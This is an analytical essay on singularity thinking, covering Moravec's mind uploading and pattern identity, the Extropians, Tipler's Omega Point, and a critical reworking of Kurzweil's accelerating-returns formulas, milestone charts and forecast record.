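Moravec's former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had long believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas, which he put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for the publisher and recommended it. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", but wanted Moravec to be franker about "wishful thinking" elsewhere in the book.

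The retina figure is the best-supported part of the calculation, because engineers had programs to compare with the cells. They had no such programs for most of the brain, so they could not know whether a cubic centimetre of it does as much work as the same volume of retina. The physicist Roger Penrose raised a more basic objection in The New York Review of Books in 1990. He rejected the premise that thinking is only computation, and if it is more than that, no number of instructions per second would be enough.

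### Why a long life needed a machine

Moravec wrote that some of his contemporaries expected medicine to extend their lives and looked forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe". But he thought long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted people to take a full part in making those discoveries.

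Moravec argued that redesigning the human body would not be enough. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components switch billions of times, and protein survives only in a narrow range of conditions. A genetically engineered superhuman, he wrote, would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moving a living brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before, so he concluded that the mind had to leave the brain.

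Moravec connected personal survival to the forecast about machines, although he saw superhuman machines first of all as a reason why living longer might disappoint. His remedy was uploading, which he called "highly desirable" as well as possible.

### The operation

In Moravec's best-known version, the patient lies awake in an operating room with the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer as powerful as a brain but with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough understanding of how human brains are built, to write a program that imitates that layer.

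The computer runs the program on the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two outputs match almost perfectly. The patient then presses a button, and electrodes feed the program's output into the brain in place of the tissue's own. When the patient is satisfied that the button makes no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer. The hand sinks a little deeper and starts again. In the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

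The button is meant to reassure the patient, but it can't test whether the patient's experience has changed. The brain produces the report of "no difference", so if the program reproduces the tissue's signals exactly, the patient will say the same words either way. The test can show that the behaviour survives, but whether the experience does too depends on the premise Penrose rejected.

In his 1986 essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec had offered gentler alternatives. A person might wear a computer like a pair of glasses for much of their life, until it could imitate them well enough to take over when they died. Or surgeons might cut the bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain and run the connection through a computer, which would gradually learn to do the work of both halves. He also borrowed a method from Vinge's novella *True Names*, in which an old woman who is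 going senile replaces each failing ability with a program and hopes to finish before she dies.

Once uploaded, a person could think a thousand times faster, keep spare copies in case of accident and visit other planets by laser beam. Moravec thought a thousandfold speed-up might be unbearably dull, so he expected one of people's first changes to their own programs to be how soon they became bored.

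### Is the copy you?

Many people who accept that all this could happen object that the machine would hold someone else. They argue that if a surgeon copies me and destroys the original, I have died, and it is no comfort that my copy enjoys exploring the universe under my name. Moravec called this view "body identity" because it ties a person to a particular lump of matter. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, which defines a person as the pattern and process in the head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly."

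Moravec argued that a person is a pattern rather than a particular body. His thought experiment was a matter transmitter, a machine that scans a person, takes the body apart and sends instructions for building an identical one elsewhere. The machine kills the traveller if a person is their body, but the traveller survives if a person is the pattern. On the pattern view, if two receivers pick up the signal, both arrivals are the traveller, just as the sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books it appears in.

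Moravec accepted that two copies of a person would begin to differ at once and would eventually be two people. In his view, destroying one at the moment the copy arrives loses nothing, while destroying it a year later is murder. In between, the loss grows with time, so a recent backup would save most of you.

Moravec's reply answers the puzzle about duplicates consistently, but it doesn't show that the patient survives. If the scan left the original awake on the table and the surgeon arrived an hour later to dispose of the body, then by Moravec's rule only that hour of divergence would be lost. But the person on the table wants to know whether they will experience anything tomorrow, and it is hard to see how the existence of a very similar person helps them. Moravec said that "intellectual acceptance" of pattern identity should overcome the objection, which advises people to believe in pattern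 identity without giving evidence for it.

The strict body view has trouble too, because living bodies constantly replace their material and nobody thinks they die of it. Continuity seems to be what matters, and the slow operation preserves it far better than the instant scan does. Someone could reasonably agree to the operation and refuse the scan, though Moravec considered them equivalent.

Moravec reasoned that if a person is a pattern, any mathematically equivalent program is the same person, even if none of its steps corresponds to anything in the original brain. A description in a book might be enough, if a sufficiently clever reader worked out what happens next. He wondered whether the pattern's future exists mathematically without any reader, but stopped there, saying he was "not prepared to take it any further for now". If that last step were right, everybody would already be immortal,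 and surgery to transfer the mind would be unnecessary.

The immortality Moravec promised is also less personal than the operation suggests. Uploaded minds would trade memories and skills until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". His 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes an economy in which programs pay for memory and computing time. An uploaded human, burdened with a simulated body, would be like a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. To compete, it would replace its parts one after another until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Moravec had already concluded in 1986 that in the very long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on our heritage alone or with copies of us among them. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci later compared this future with the promises of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing.

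### Rebuilding the dead

Pattern identity also suggested a way to bring back people who had died before anyone could scan them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec proposed that superintelligent archaeologists could combine a person's genes, handwriting, medical records and acquaintances' memories with atomic-scale measurements of buried objects, and might then reconstruct the long dead "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life".

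The American journal The New Atlantis objects that nearly all such records are external. A cinema ticket shows that someone may have seen a film, but not what they thought of it. Moravec estimated that a human brain holds up to 10^15 bits of information and human DNA about a billion, a millionth as much. A long book holds perhaps ten million. General knowledge of human brains would supply much of the rest, but it would supply the same details for Isaac Newton as for any other man with the same genes who wrote the same book. If different minds would have left the same records, greater intelligence can't determine which one did.

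By 1992 Moravec no longer required simulations of the past to be accurate. He wrote that if future minds used even a tiny fraction of their power to think about the past, they would replay human history many times, with variations, and that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of those replays. His argument depends on the assumptions that such minds will exist, that they will take an interest in us, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious.

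### The Extropians

These ideas attracted an organized following in California, the Extropians. Max More, a philosopher born in Britain as Max O'Connor, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell in 1988. The name was meant as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. An electronic mailing list followed in the early 1990s. The Observer (1995) described the movement as a mixture of free-market economics, science fiction, cryonics and nanotechnology, with a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!". Members had coined the word "cryocrastination" for putting off arrangements to be frozen.

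Max More set out the Extropians' beliefs in a numbered list of principles. The version of 7 August 1992, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, begins with "Boundless Expansion", meaning more intelligence and power, "an unlimited lifespan" and, at the end, "infinite existence". A later version, in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy*, keeps the unlimited lifespan but replaces "infinite existence" with "advancing without end" and "personal power" with "effectiveness".

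More was open about both his hostility to religion and his wish to replace it. In the version of *The Extropian Principles* posted to the mailing list in 1996, he says that religions gave people a sense of purpose but "stifled progress", and that Extropian philosophy would give them an "inspiring and uplifting meaning" founded on science and reason.

Most of the Extropian principles state aims, which can't be false. Someone may seek an unlimited lifespan without predicting that they will get one. But the third principle, "Dynamic Optimism", recommends "positive expectations" to motivate action. Expecting success may well help people succeed, but an expectation adopted for that reason is poor evidence about when machines will surpass people or whether ageing can be cured.

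Not all Extropians liked the word "singularity". In a 2002 debate with Ray Kurzweil, More preferred to picture a "surge" into the future instead of a wall across it. They also discussed the worry that some believers would wait passively for the singularity, as certain Christians wait for the rapture, when they expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven.

The Extropians' mailing list has continued past the Institute's peak. In May 2025 a member posted an AI program's report on Fedorov's plan to raise the dead (BillK, 2025, *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection*) and wondered whether evil people should be raised too.

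### Tipler's resurrection

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, saw no need to make a hope of this kind sound secular. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) claimed that theology is a branch of physics and that physicists can calculate the likelihood of the resurrection of the dead as they calculate the properties of the electron. He said he had begun his career as a convinced atheist. He dedicated the book to relatives of his wife who had died in occupied Poland, two of them shot by the Nazis. They had died hoping for resurrection, and he promised to show that their hope would be fulfilled.

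The argument starts from the claim that a human being is a machine and the soul a program that runs on the brain. Intelligent life spreads from the Earth until it controls the whole universe, in about 10^19 years by the estimate in Johnson's review. At about that time the universe stops expanding and begins to collapse towards a single final point. The equations governing the collapse are chaotic, so small pushes in the right places have enormous effects, and life can use them to steer the collapse so that it supplies ever more energy.

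With ever more energy, thought can go ever faster. Suppose its speed doubles each time the remaining time halves. Each interval then contains the same number of thoughts, and there are infinitely many intervals before the end. The universe lasts a finite time by an outside clock, but nobody inside it ever reaches a last thought. The speed of thought follows the same hyperbolic curve as before, but Tipler took the curve's infinity literally. He called the final state the Omega Point, after Teilhard, and identified it with God.

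Unlimited computing would also solve Moravec's problem with missing records. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Omega Point Theory*, Tipler holds that full information about the history of the universe becomes available near the end. Even without it, a computer with no limits could simulate every human being who might ever have lived, including everyone who did. This required pattern identity, which Tipler defended at length. He took Thomas Aquinas's puzzle about how God could resurrect a cannibal whose atoms all belong to other people seriously, and was annoyed when an audience of theologians laughed at it. Pattern identity solves the puzzle because two people may share atoms without sharing a pattern.

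Other chapters of Tipler's book covered heaven, hell and purgatory, and he suggested a physical counterpart for the Holy Spirit. The astronomer York, in *Something to Offend Everyone*, found the book stimulating and well presented, and thought it gave both physicists and theologians reason to be offended.

Even if the physics is right, Tipler shows at most that life must steer the collapse of the universe to survive forever, but not that it will succeed. Unlimited power would make raising the dead easy, which removes one reason for refusing, but it doesn't establish that anyone would do it.

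The physics was already doubtful in 1994. The collapse requires the universe to contain enough matter for gravity to halt its expansion, and a newspaper column that October, reprinted by Science Musings (1994), pointed out that there was no convincing evidence that it does. In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring the distances of exploding stars found that the expansion is speeding up. Unless whatever drives the acceleration weakens or reverses, the universe will never collapse, so the Omega Point will never occur.

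Tipler had written that he would believe the equations "until I have experimental evidence to the contrary". This put him at greater risk of being wrong than anyone who hopes for immortality without saying how it would happen. The discovery does not rule out Moravec's proposal, because uploading a mind requires a scanner and a computer but does not depend on how the universe ends.

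## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a forecast

Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict that a desktop computer would match a human brain around 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that recognise text and speech, turned the same kind of extrapolation into a general law of history. He proposed the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, gave the mathematics in an essay in 2001, and in 2005 used it to date the singularity to 2045. He published his formulas, so anyone can rework the forecast.

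### The law and its evidence

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that forecasters go wrong by expecting the present pace of change to continue. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so people mistake it for steady growth. Hardly anyone noticed when the internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 machines in two years in the 1980s, but its growth from 20 million to 80 million in the same time a decade later was widely noticed.

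Under the law, each stage supplies better tools for the next. Kurzweil applied this feedback loop to every evolutionary process and treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to develop, and the first tools took tens of thousands. By 2001, he thought, a fundamental change of method, or "paradigm shift", took only a few years. He added a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on a technology as it gets cheaper, so the growth rate itself grows. He called this "double exponential" growth.

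His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, plotted by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. On the chart's logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, so Kurzweil argued that the end of Moore's law would not stop the trend.

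### From exponential to double exponential

Kurzweil's model uses V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth and matches Sandberg's equation with φ equal to 1. If discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates, φ falls below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. Kurzweil assumed the value 1 without deriving it, and thought it conservative because inventions multiply one another's effects.

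He then let N, the money people spend on computing, grow exponentially too, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). The rate at which people gain knowledge now depends on both spending and computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], a double exponential. Kurzweil gave it in this form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2001 he had made an error in the last step of the derivation, so his formula then was exponential only in the square of time, and its growth rate rises linearly.

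He fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The model doesn't explain this curve, however. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. Kurzweil expected yearly spending to rise about tenfold, from $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion in 2030, so the growth rate should also rise about tenfold, and computing power should double every six weeks by 2030. But on the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by only 36% over those 25 years. Either extra money buys far less progress than the model assumes, or the acceleration in the data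 has some other cause. The curve describes the past well, but the model gives no independent reason to expect it to continue.

### Twenty thousand years in one century

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil claims that people will see "twenty thousand years of progress" in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade, at twice the 2000 rate, is then worth 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years.

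This sum treats progress as moving through each whole decade at the speed it reaches only at the end. Using the speed at the start of each decade gives a total of 10,230. If the speed rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800, so Kurzweil's figure is about a third too high. The same shortcut explains his statement that a century of progress would take only 25 years, since 20 + 40 + (5 × 8) = 100. With smooth growth, it would take about 30 years.

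Applying the rule to the past reveals a larger difficulty. Suppose a paradigm shift took five years in 2000. If the pace had always doubled every decade, a shift would have taken more than 5,000 years in 1900, yet Kurzweil wrote that by the year 1000 one took only a century or two. The ten-year doubling time must therefore be recent. He accepted this, and said that the acceleration was itself accelerating. But his claim about the twenty-first century then projects ten doublings from a doubling time that had held for a few decades at most.

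It is also unclear what doubles. Calculations per second can be counted, but "progress" has no unit, and the number of paradigm shifts depends on who decides what qualifies as one. Kurzweil (2020) reprinted the 20,000-year figure unchanged in *celebrating*, a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of his book.

*Appendix L*, a critic's supplement on Kurzweil, takes him to say that progress will double in 14 years, then again in seven, "and so on", and calls the result absurd. It would be absurd if the waiting times kept halving, since 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. In Kurzweil's published formulas, however, the doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the criticism is fair to his looser wording but not to his mathematics.

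### The brain, 2029 and 2045

To forecast machine intelligence from computing power, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's compromise figure of 1988. In the 2005 book he used 10^16, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and estimated that simulating every detail of every neuron would take 10^19.

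As in Moravec's forecast, such differences move the date by only a few years. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 and a thousand times as many within the next nine years.

Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans were doubling about as fast, and researchers quickly turned the data into working models. So he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Turing proposed in 1950, judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

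AI Impacts objects that this shows only that knowledge of the brain is growing fast in some sense. Kurzweil never calculated when the software would be ready, so his argument for 2029 is weaker than his argument for affordable hardware in 2023. The six-year gap between the dates is a guess at how far software will lag behind hardware.

The calculation for 2045 uses hardware alone:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
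2. People will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year they will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also make 10^26, so each year's new machines will match the whole of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

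Kurzweil wrote that the third step would not yet be the singularity because it would not expand intelligence profoundly enough. He expected the fourth step to be the singularity, so he set the date at 2045.

Kurzweil's own formula doesn't quite give 2045. It gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, which matches the date in the book's appendix. In 2045, the computing capacity produced that year is about 24 million times human capacity, well short of a billion. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil compared one year's new machines with all living brains, when he should have used the total stock of machines. The distinction makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

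### A threshold without a singularity

Neither of Kurzweil's curves ever reaches infinity, so neither has a mathematical singularity in 2045. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, writing that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". The growth would only look infinite to people with present-day minds. In the 2005 appendix he worked through several equations that do reach infinity at a finite date, including Sandberg's with φ above 1, and rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with limited matter and energy.

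So the date depends on which threshold one chooses, and Kurzweil himself wrote, "I set the date for the Singularity". AI Impacts questions the billionfold threshold, since machines equal to all of humanity would presumably be disruptive already. The table below gives the year in which Kurzweil's formula reaches other possible thresholds, using his figures of $1 trillion a year and 10^16 calculations per second for a brain.

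| Capacity added each year, compared with all human brains | Year on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

If a brain needs 10^19 calculations per second, each threshold moves down a row.

The threshold has also changed, while the date has stayed the same. The threshold is a billionfold in *The Singularity Is Near* and in later statements quoted in the magazine article *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*. According to Penguin's publicity text for a later Kurzweil book, people connected to AI in 2045 will become a millionfold more intelligent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the later texts describe people merging with machines, whereas the 2005 calculation compares a year's new machines with all existing brains. But if the threshold had determined the date, a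 thousandfold change in it should have moved the date by several years.

The website of *The Singularity Is Near* defines the singularity differently, as the point when technical progress becomes too fast for people who have not enhanced their minds to follow. This may be closer to what most readers understand by the word, but it includes no number, so Kurzweil's formulas can't date it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, reports that he takes the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The law could at most prove that computing will become extremely cheap.

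### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil applies his law to the whole history of life as well as to computers, and he supports this wider claim with a different chart. Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* gives the principle in his words: as order increases exponentially, "the time between salient events grows shorter". The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. The points fall in a nearly straight line towards the present.

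For one version Kurzweil used data from Theodore Modis, who taught at a business school in Monterrey, Mexico. Modis worried that his own choice of events would be biased, so he collected 13 lists, with 203 events in total, from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and a Nobel-winning biochemist. He grouped events with similar dates and averaged the dates in each group, which gave him 28 "canonical milestones".

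Because of the averaging, one milestone combines the first primates with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and dates both to 54.6 million years ago. Kurzweil remarks in a note that this is too recent for the dinosaurs' extinction, which happened about 66 million years ago. Another milestone combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. If Modis had counted these separately, the gaps around 1900 would have been much shorter.

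Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tested the milestones mathematically. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became one milestone per century, and looked for the best-fitting curve. An exponential fitted badly. The best fit was a hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The formula has a pole in 2029, and each gap it predicts is slightly less than half the time left until then. The table compares some of the gaps with the formula.

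| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion, first land plants | 430 million | 220 million | 209 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1,200 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
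| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Korotayev found it strange that Kurzweil had missed this, because a few pages after the chart Kurzweil printed a hyperbola of the same shape to explain what a mathematical singularity is. Kurzweil nevertheless continued to call the acceleration exponential.

Kurzweil also came close to the answer in his appendix, where he rejected an equation in which knowledge grows at a rate that rises by a fixed factor with every unit of knowledge. Bellina and colleagues later fitted the milestones with an equation of this form, in which every new milestone multiplies the rate by about 1.67, because new things can combine with everything that already exists. If Kurzweil's law were about milestones, it would lead to a true singularity a few years from now. Bellina and colleagues warn against using their fit for long-range prediction because,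 as with population, the infinity depends on perfectly continuous growth.

### Did the events speed up, or only the lists?

The remarkable fit may have a simpler explanation than a law of history. People know and care more about recent times, so anyone who writes a history of the world gives recent periods more room. If each chapter covers half as many years as the one before, the chapter headings will lie on a hyperbola that ends near the author's own lifetime, whatever actually happened.

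Modis's list also reflects a human point of view. From the first mammals onwards, nearly all its natural milestones lie on the branch of life that leads to humans, and they include the first orangutan. A history of bacteria or beetles would not speed up towards 2000. Teilhard's critics made a similar objection to his use of the fossil record.

Korotayev had many complaints of his own about the choice and dating of events, but he changed his mind when he analysed a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing of Modis's work. The two men shared no sources, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only one of Panov's 20 events has both the same name and the same date as one of Modis's, and the two lists hardly correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet Panov's events also fit a hyperbola, with its pole in 2027, which suggests to Korotayev that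 both men had found a real pattern.

The agreement could equally reflect a shared bias. If two authors disagree about which events mattered and still get the same curve, the curve may come from how people space events when they write history, and using independent sources would not remove that bias. Lists from other periods would be one way to check this. Henry Adams's sequence of ever shorter phases ended in 1921, 12 years after he wrote. A bias toward recent events would produce an end date that close to the time of writing, though this is only one example and his rule was arbitrary.

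Korotayev was also impressed that the population equation of 1960 has the same form and gives almost the same date, 2027. Bellina and colleagues think this comparison is mistaken because one hyperbola describes the total number of people and the other describes the rate of milestones. Korotayev recognises the difference and cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a similar factor, about 2.5 to 2.8, between one of Panov's milestones and the next, which would link the two curves.

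Some of the acceleration is real. Stone tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, and no list of milestones could make the Stone Age as eventful as the twentieth century. But the lists can't establish the exact shape of the curve, which determines the predicted date of the singularity.

The formula predicts milestones for the years since Modis compiled his list. His last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is dated 1995. The hyperbola puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and by October 2026 it predicts an event on the scale of the steam engine every 13 months. An enthusiast could probably match each date to something in the history of AI. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, it is hard to see what could refute the prediction.

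### Modis's midpoint and Kurzweil's stack of curves

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own data. According to Korotayev, Modis thinks the pace of change peaked around 2000 and will now decline. In this reading, history follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and the present is near its midpoint. Milestones would come further apart, and by 2050 the pace would be back to that of 1950. Change would still continue, with half of it yet to come.

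The first half of an S-curve can look much like the start of runaway growth, so the milestones up to 2000 can't show who is right. Korotayev sides with Modis and thinks technological and economic growth have begun to slow, as population growth did decades before the date when its earlier trend would have reached infinity. He expects the turn towards slower change in the late 2020s.

In 2001, Kurzweil agreed that every particular technology follows an S-curve. He wrote that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that each time one technology had approached its limit, another had taken over, so the series of S-curves added up to continuing exponential growth. This had happened at least four times in computing. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made of carbon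 nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms.

The reply describes twentieth-century computing well, but as a prediction it depends on each new technology arriving on time and improving on the last by a large enough factor. Four successful transitions between technologies make a fifth more likely but don't guarantee it. Double exponential growth also requires the transitions to come faster or bring larger gains each time.

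Others expected progress to slow. Walsh cites Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his co-author Greaves, who described a "complexity brake" in 2011. They argued that the more deeply researchers understand a natural system, the more specialised their knowledge and the more complicated their theories must become, so each further step takes more effort. Allen and Greaves applied this argument to the study of the mind, on which Kurzweil's software forecast relies.

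Walsh also points out that some problems get harder faster than computers improve. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Growth in computing power may therefore produce much smaller growth in what machines can do.

Kurzweil's own figures also imply a limit to the curve. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. In the 2005 book he estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second, and at the very most about 10^50. But in a note he extended his curve to the end of the century and got 10^60 calculations per second for $1,000. For that, $1,000 would have to buy at least ten million tonnes of matter, all computing at the highest speed physics allows. So the curve must flatten before 2100, as an S-curve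 does. This doesn't affect his forecast for 2045, when the figures are still far below the limit.

### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions generously. According to *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he claims that 86% of the 147 he has made since the 1990s were accurate. That figure depends on what he counts as a prediction and how strictly he marks it, and it gives an easy guess about next decade's gadgets the same weight as a claim about human life.

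In his 1999 book, Kurzweil expected the computer of 2009 to be the size of a tablet or smaller, with a good but fairly conventional screen, which was about right. For 2019 he predicted computers that were largely invisible, with most images projected straight into the eye, but these did not arrive. He also predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, when it was about 73 years worldwide and 84 in Japan. His forecasts were more accurate when he was extending a trend in electronics than when he was predicting human lifespans, for which he had no comparable trend.

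Even in computing, the acceleration seems to have stopped. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for personal computers, at $1,999, or roughly $1,100 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 10^14 ordinary calculations a second. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^16 for $1,000 in that year, about 500 times more, so by this measure computing was about eight years behind his schedule.

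The comparison is a little harsh, because neural networks can use faster, less precise arithmetic, and Kurzweil allowed for this. Nvidia lists about 3.4 × 10^15 such operations a second for the card, which would put it roughly four years behind.

Growth has continued, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected. From the formula's value for 2000 to the ordinary speed of this card, computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.6 years. In 2001 he reported that it was doubling every year, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. If it stays at 1.6 years, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2090 instead of 2049. One card can't settle the matter, but the comparison shows how much the 2045 forecast depends on growth speeding up as well as continuing.

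The expected successor to flat chips did not take over either. An updated version of Kurzweil's chart covers 120 years, and its seven most recent points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which are silicon chips that do thousands of calculations at once. One could call them a sixth technology or a late stage of the fifth, and the theory of successive S-curves has no rule for deciding.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still open, and Penguin repeats it as "by the end of this decade". In 2001 he called copying the brain the most compelling way to get intelligent software. He also suggested training large neural networks to read, which he expected them to manage in the 2010s, and then letting them work through the world's literature. Today's leading AI systems have followed a path closer to the second route, learning mostly from text, and brain scans contributed little. If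 machines match people by 2029, Kurzweil will have got the date right, although the brain research he based it on played only a small part.

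## What Kurzweil promised: merged minds, indefinite life and a God still to come

Kurzweil forecast that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he also wrote that people would merge with the machines, be able to "live as long as we want", and eventually fill the universe with their intelligence.

### Six epochs

Kurzweil places the merger in a history of the universe divided into six epochs. In each epoch, the existing ways of storing and processing information give rise to a better way.

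1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms form after the Big Bang, and their structures hold information.
2. **Biology.** Molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA records what evolution has tried.
3. **Brains.** Animals take in information through their senses and store it in nervous systems.
4. **Technology.** People build devices that store and process information outside their bodies.
5. **Merger.** Human intelligence combines with its technology. The singularity begins here.
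6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges matter and energy so that they compute as efficiently as physics allows.

The first four epochs are history and the last two are predictions. Kurzweil chose the stages by looking back, and no rule leads from one to the next. He expects the fifth because computing power has grown much faster than brains evolved. Evolution added about a cubic inch to the most advanced brains every 100,000 years, while computing power was doubling every year. That comparison gives some reason to think machines will overtake brains, but no reason to think the two will merge.

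Kurzweil called the sixth epoch "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". Yet he had just written that the singularity would also strengthen people's destructive inclinations, so "its full story has not yet been written". If the outcome could still be bad, the sixth epoch is a hope about how people will behave.

### How the merger would work

Kurzweil expected engineers to build nanobots, robots measured in thousandths of a millimetre. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. They could create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and expand a person's ability to think. Others would work in the rest of the body, helping to reverse ageing.

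He argued that once people have implants in their brains, the implants will soon do most of the thinking, because their power doubles every year while the biological part stays the same. If the implants begin with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, they will equal it after ten years and have a thousand times as much after twenty.

He also used this gradual growth to answer the objection that an uploaded copy would be someone else. He expected most people to add implants bit by bit and never go through a sudden scan. Eventually the biological brain would do only a tiny share of the thinking, and its death would be a minor loss. Like Moravec, Kurzweil identified a person with a pattern, and he called himself a "patternist". In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that people would bring their knowledge, skills and personality quirks to the merger.

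This improves on Moravec's surgery in one respect, since nobody has to remove working brain tissue. But a device doesn't become part of a person by doing some of their computing. *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a *Rolling Stone* profile (Kushner, 2009), describes Kurzweil holding up his phone at a lecture and predicting that such devices would move into our bodies and brains. A phone already does far more arithmetic than its owner, yet nobody thinks the owner lives on in it. The gradual route works only if the implants take over the person's experience as well as help with their thinking. Kurzweil accepts that no objective test can prove that anything is conscious, so nobody could check whether this had happened.

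### Three bridges and an escape velocity

None of this would help people who die before the nanobots arrive. In *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman described three "bridges". The first is to use what doctors already know about diet, exercise and supplements to stay healthy. That should keep people alive until the second, when biotechnology lets doctors change the processes that cause disease and ageing. The second should in turn keep them alive until the third, when nanotechnology combined with AI would rebuild the body and brain.

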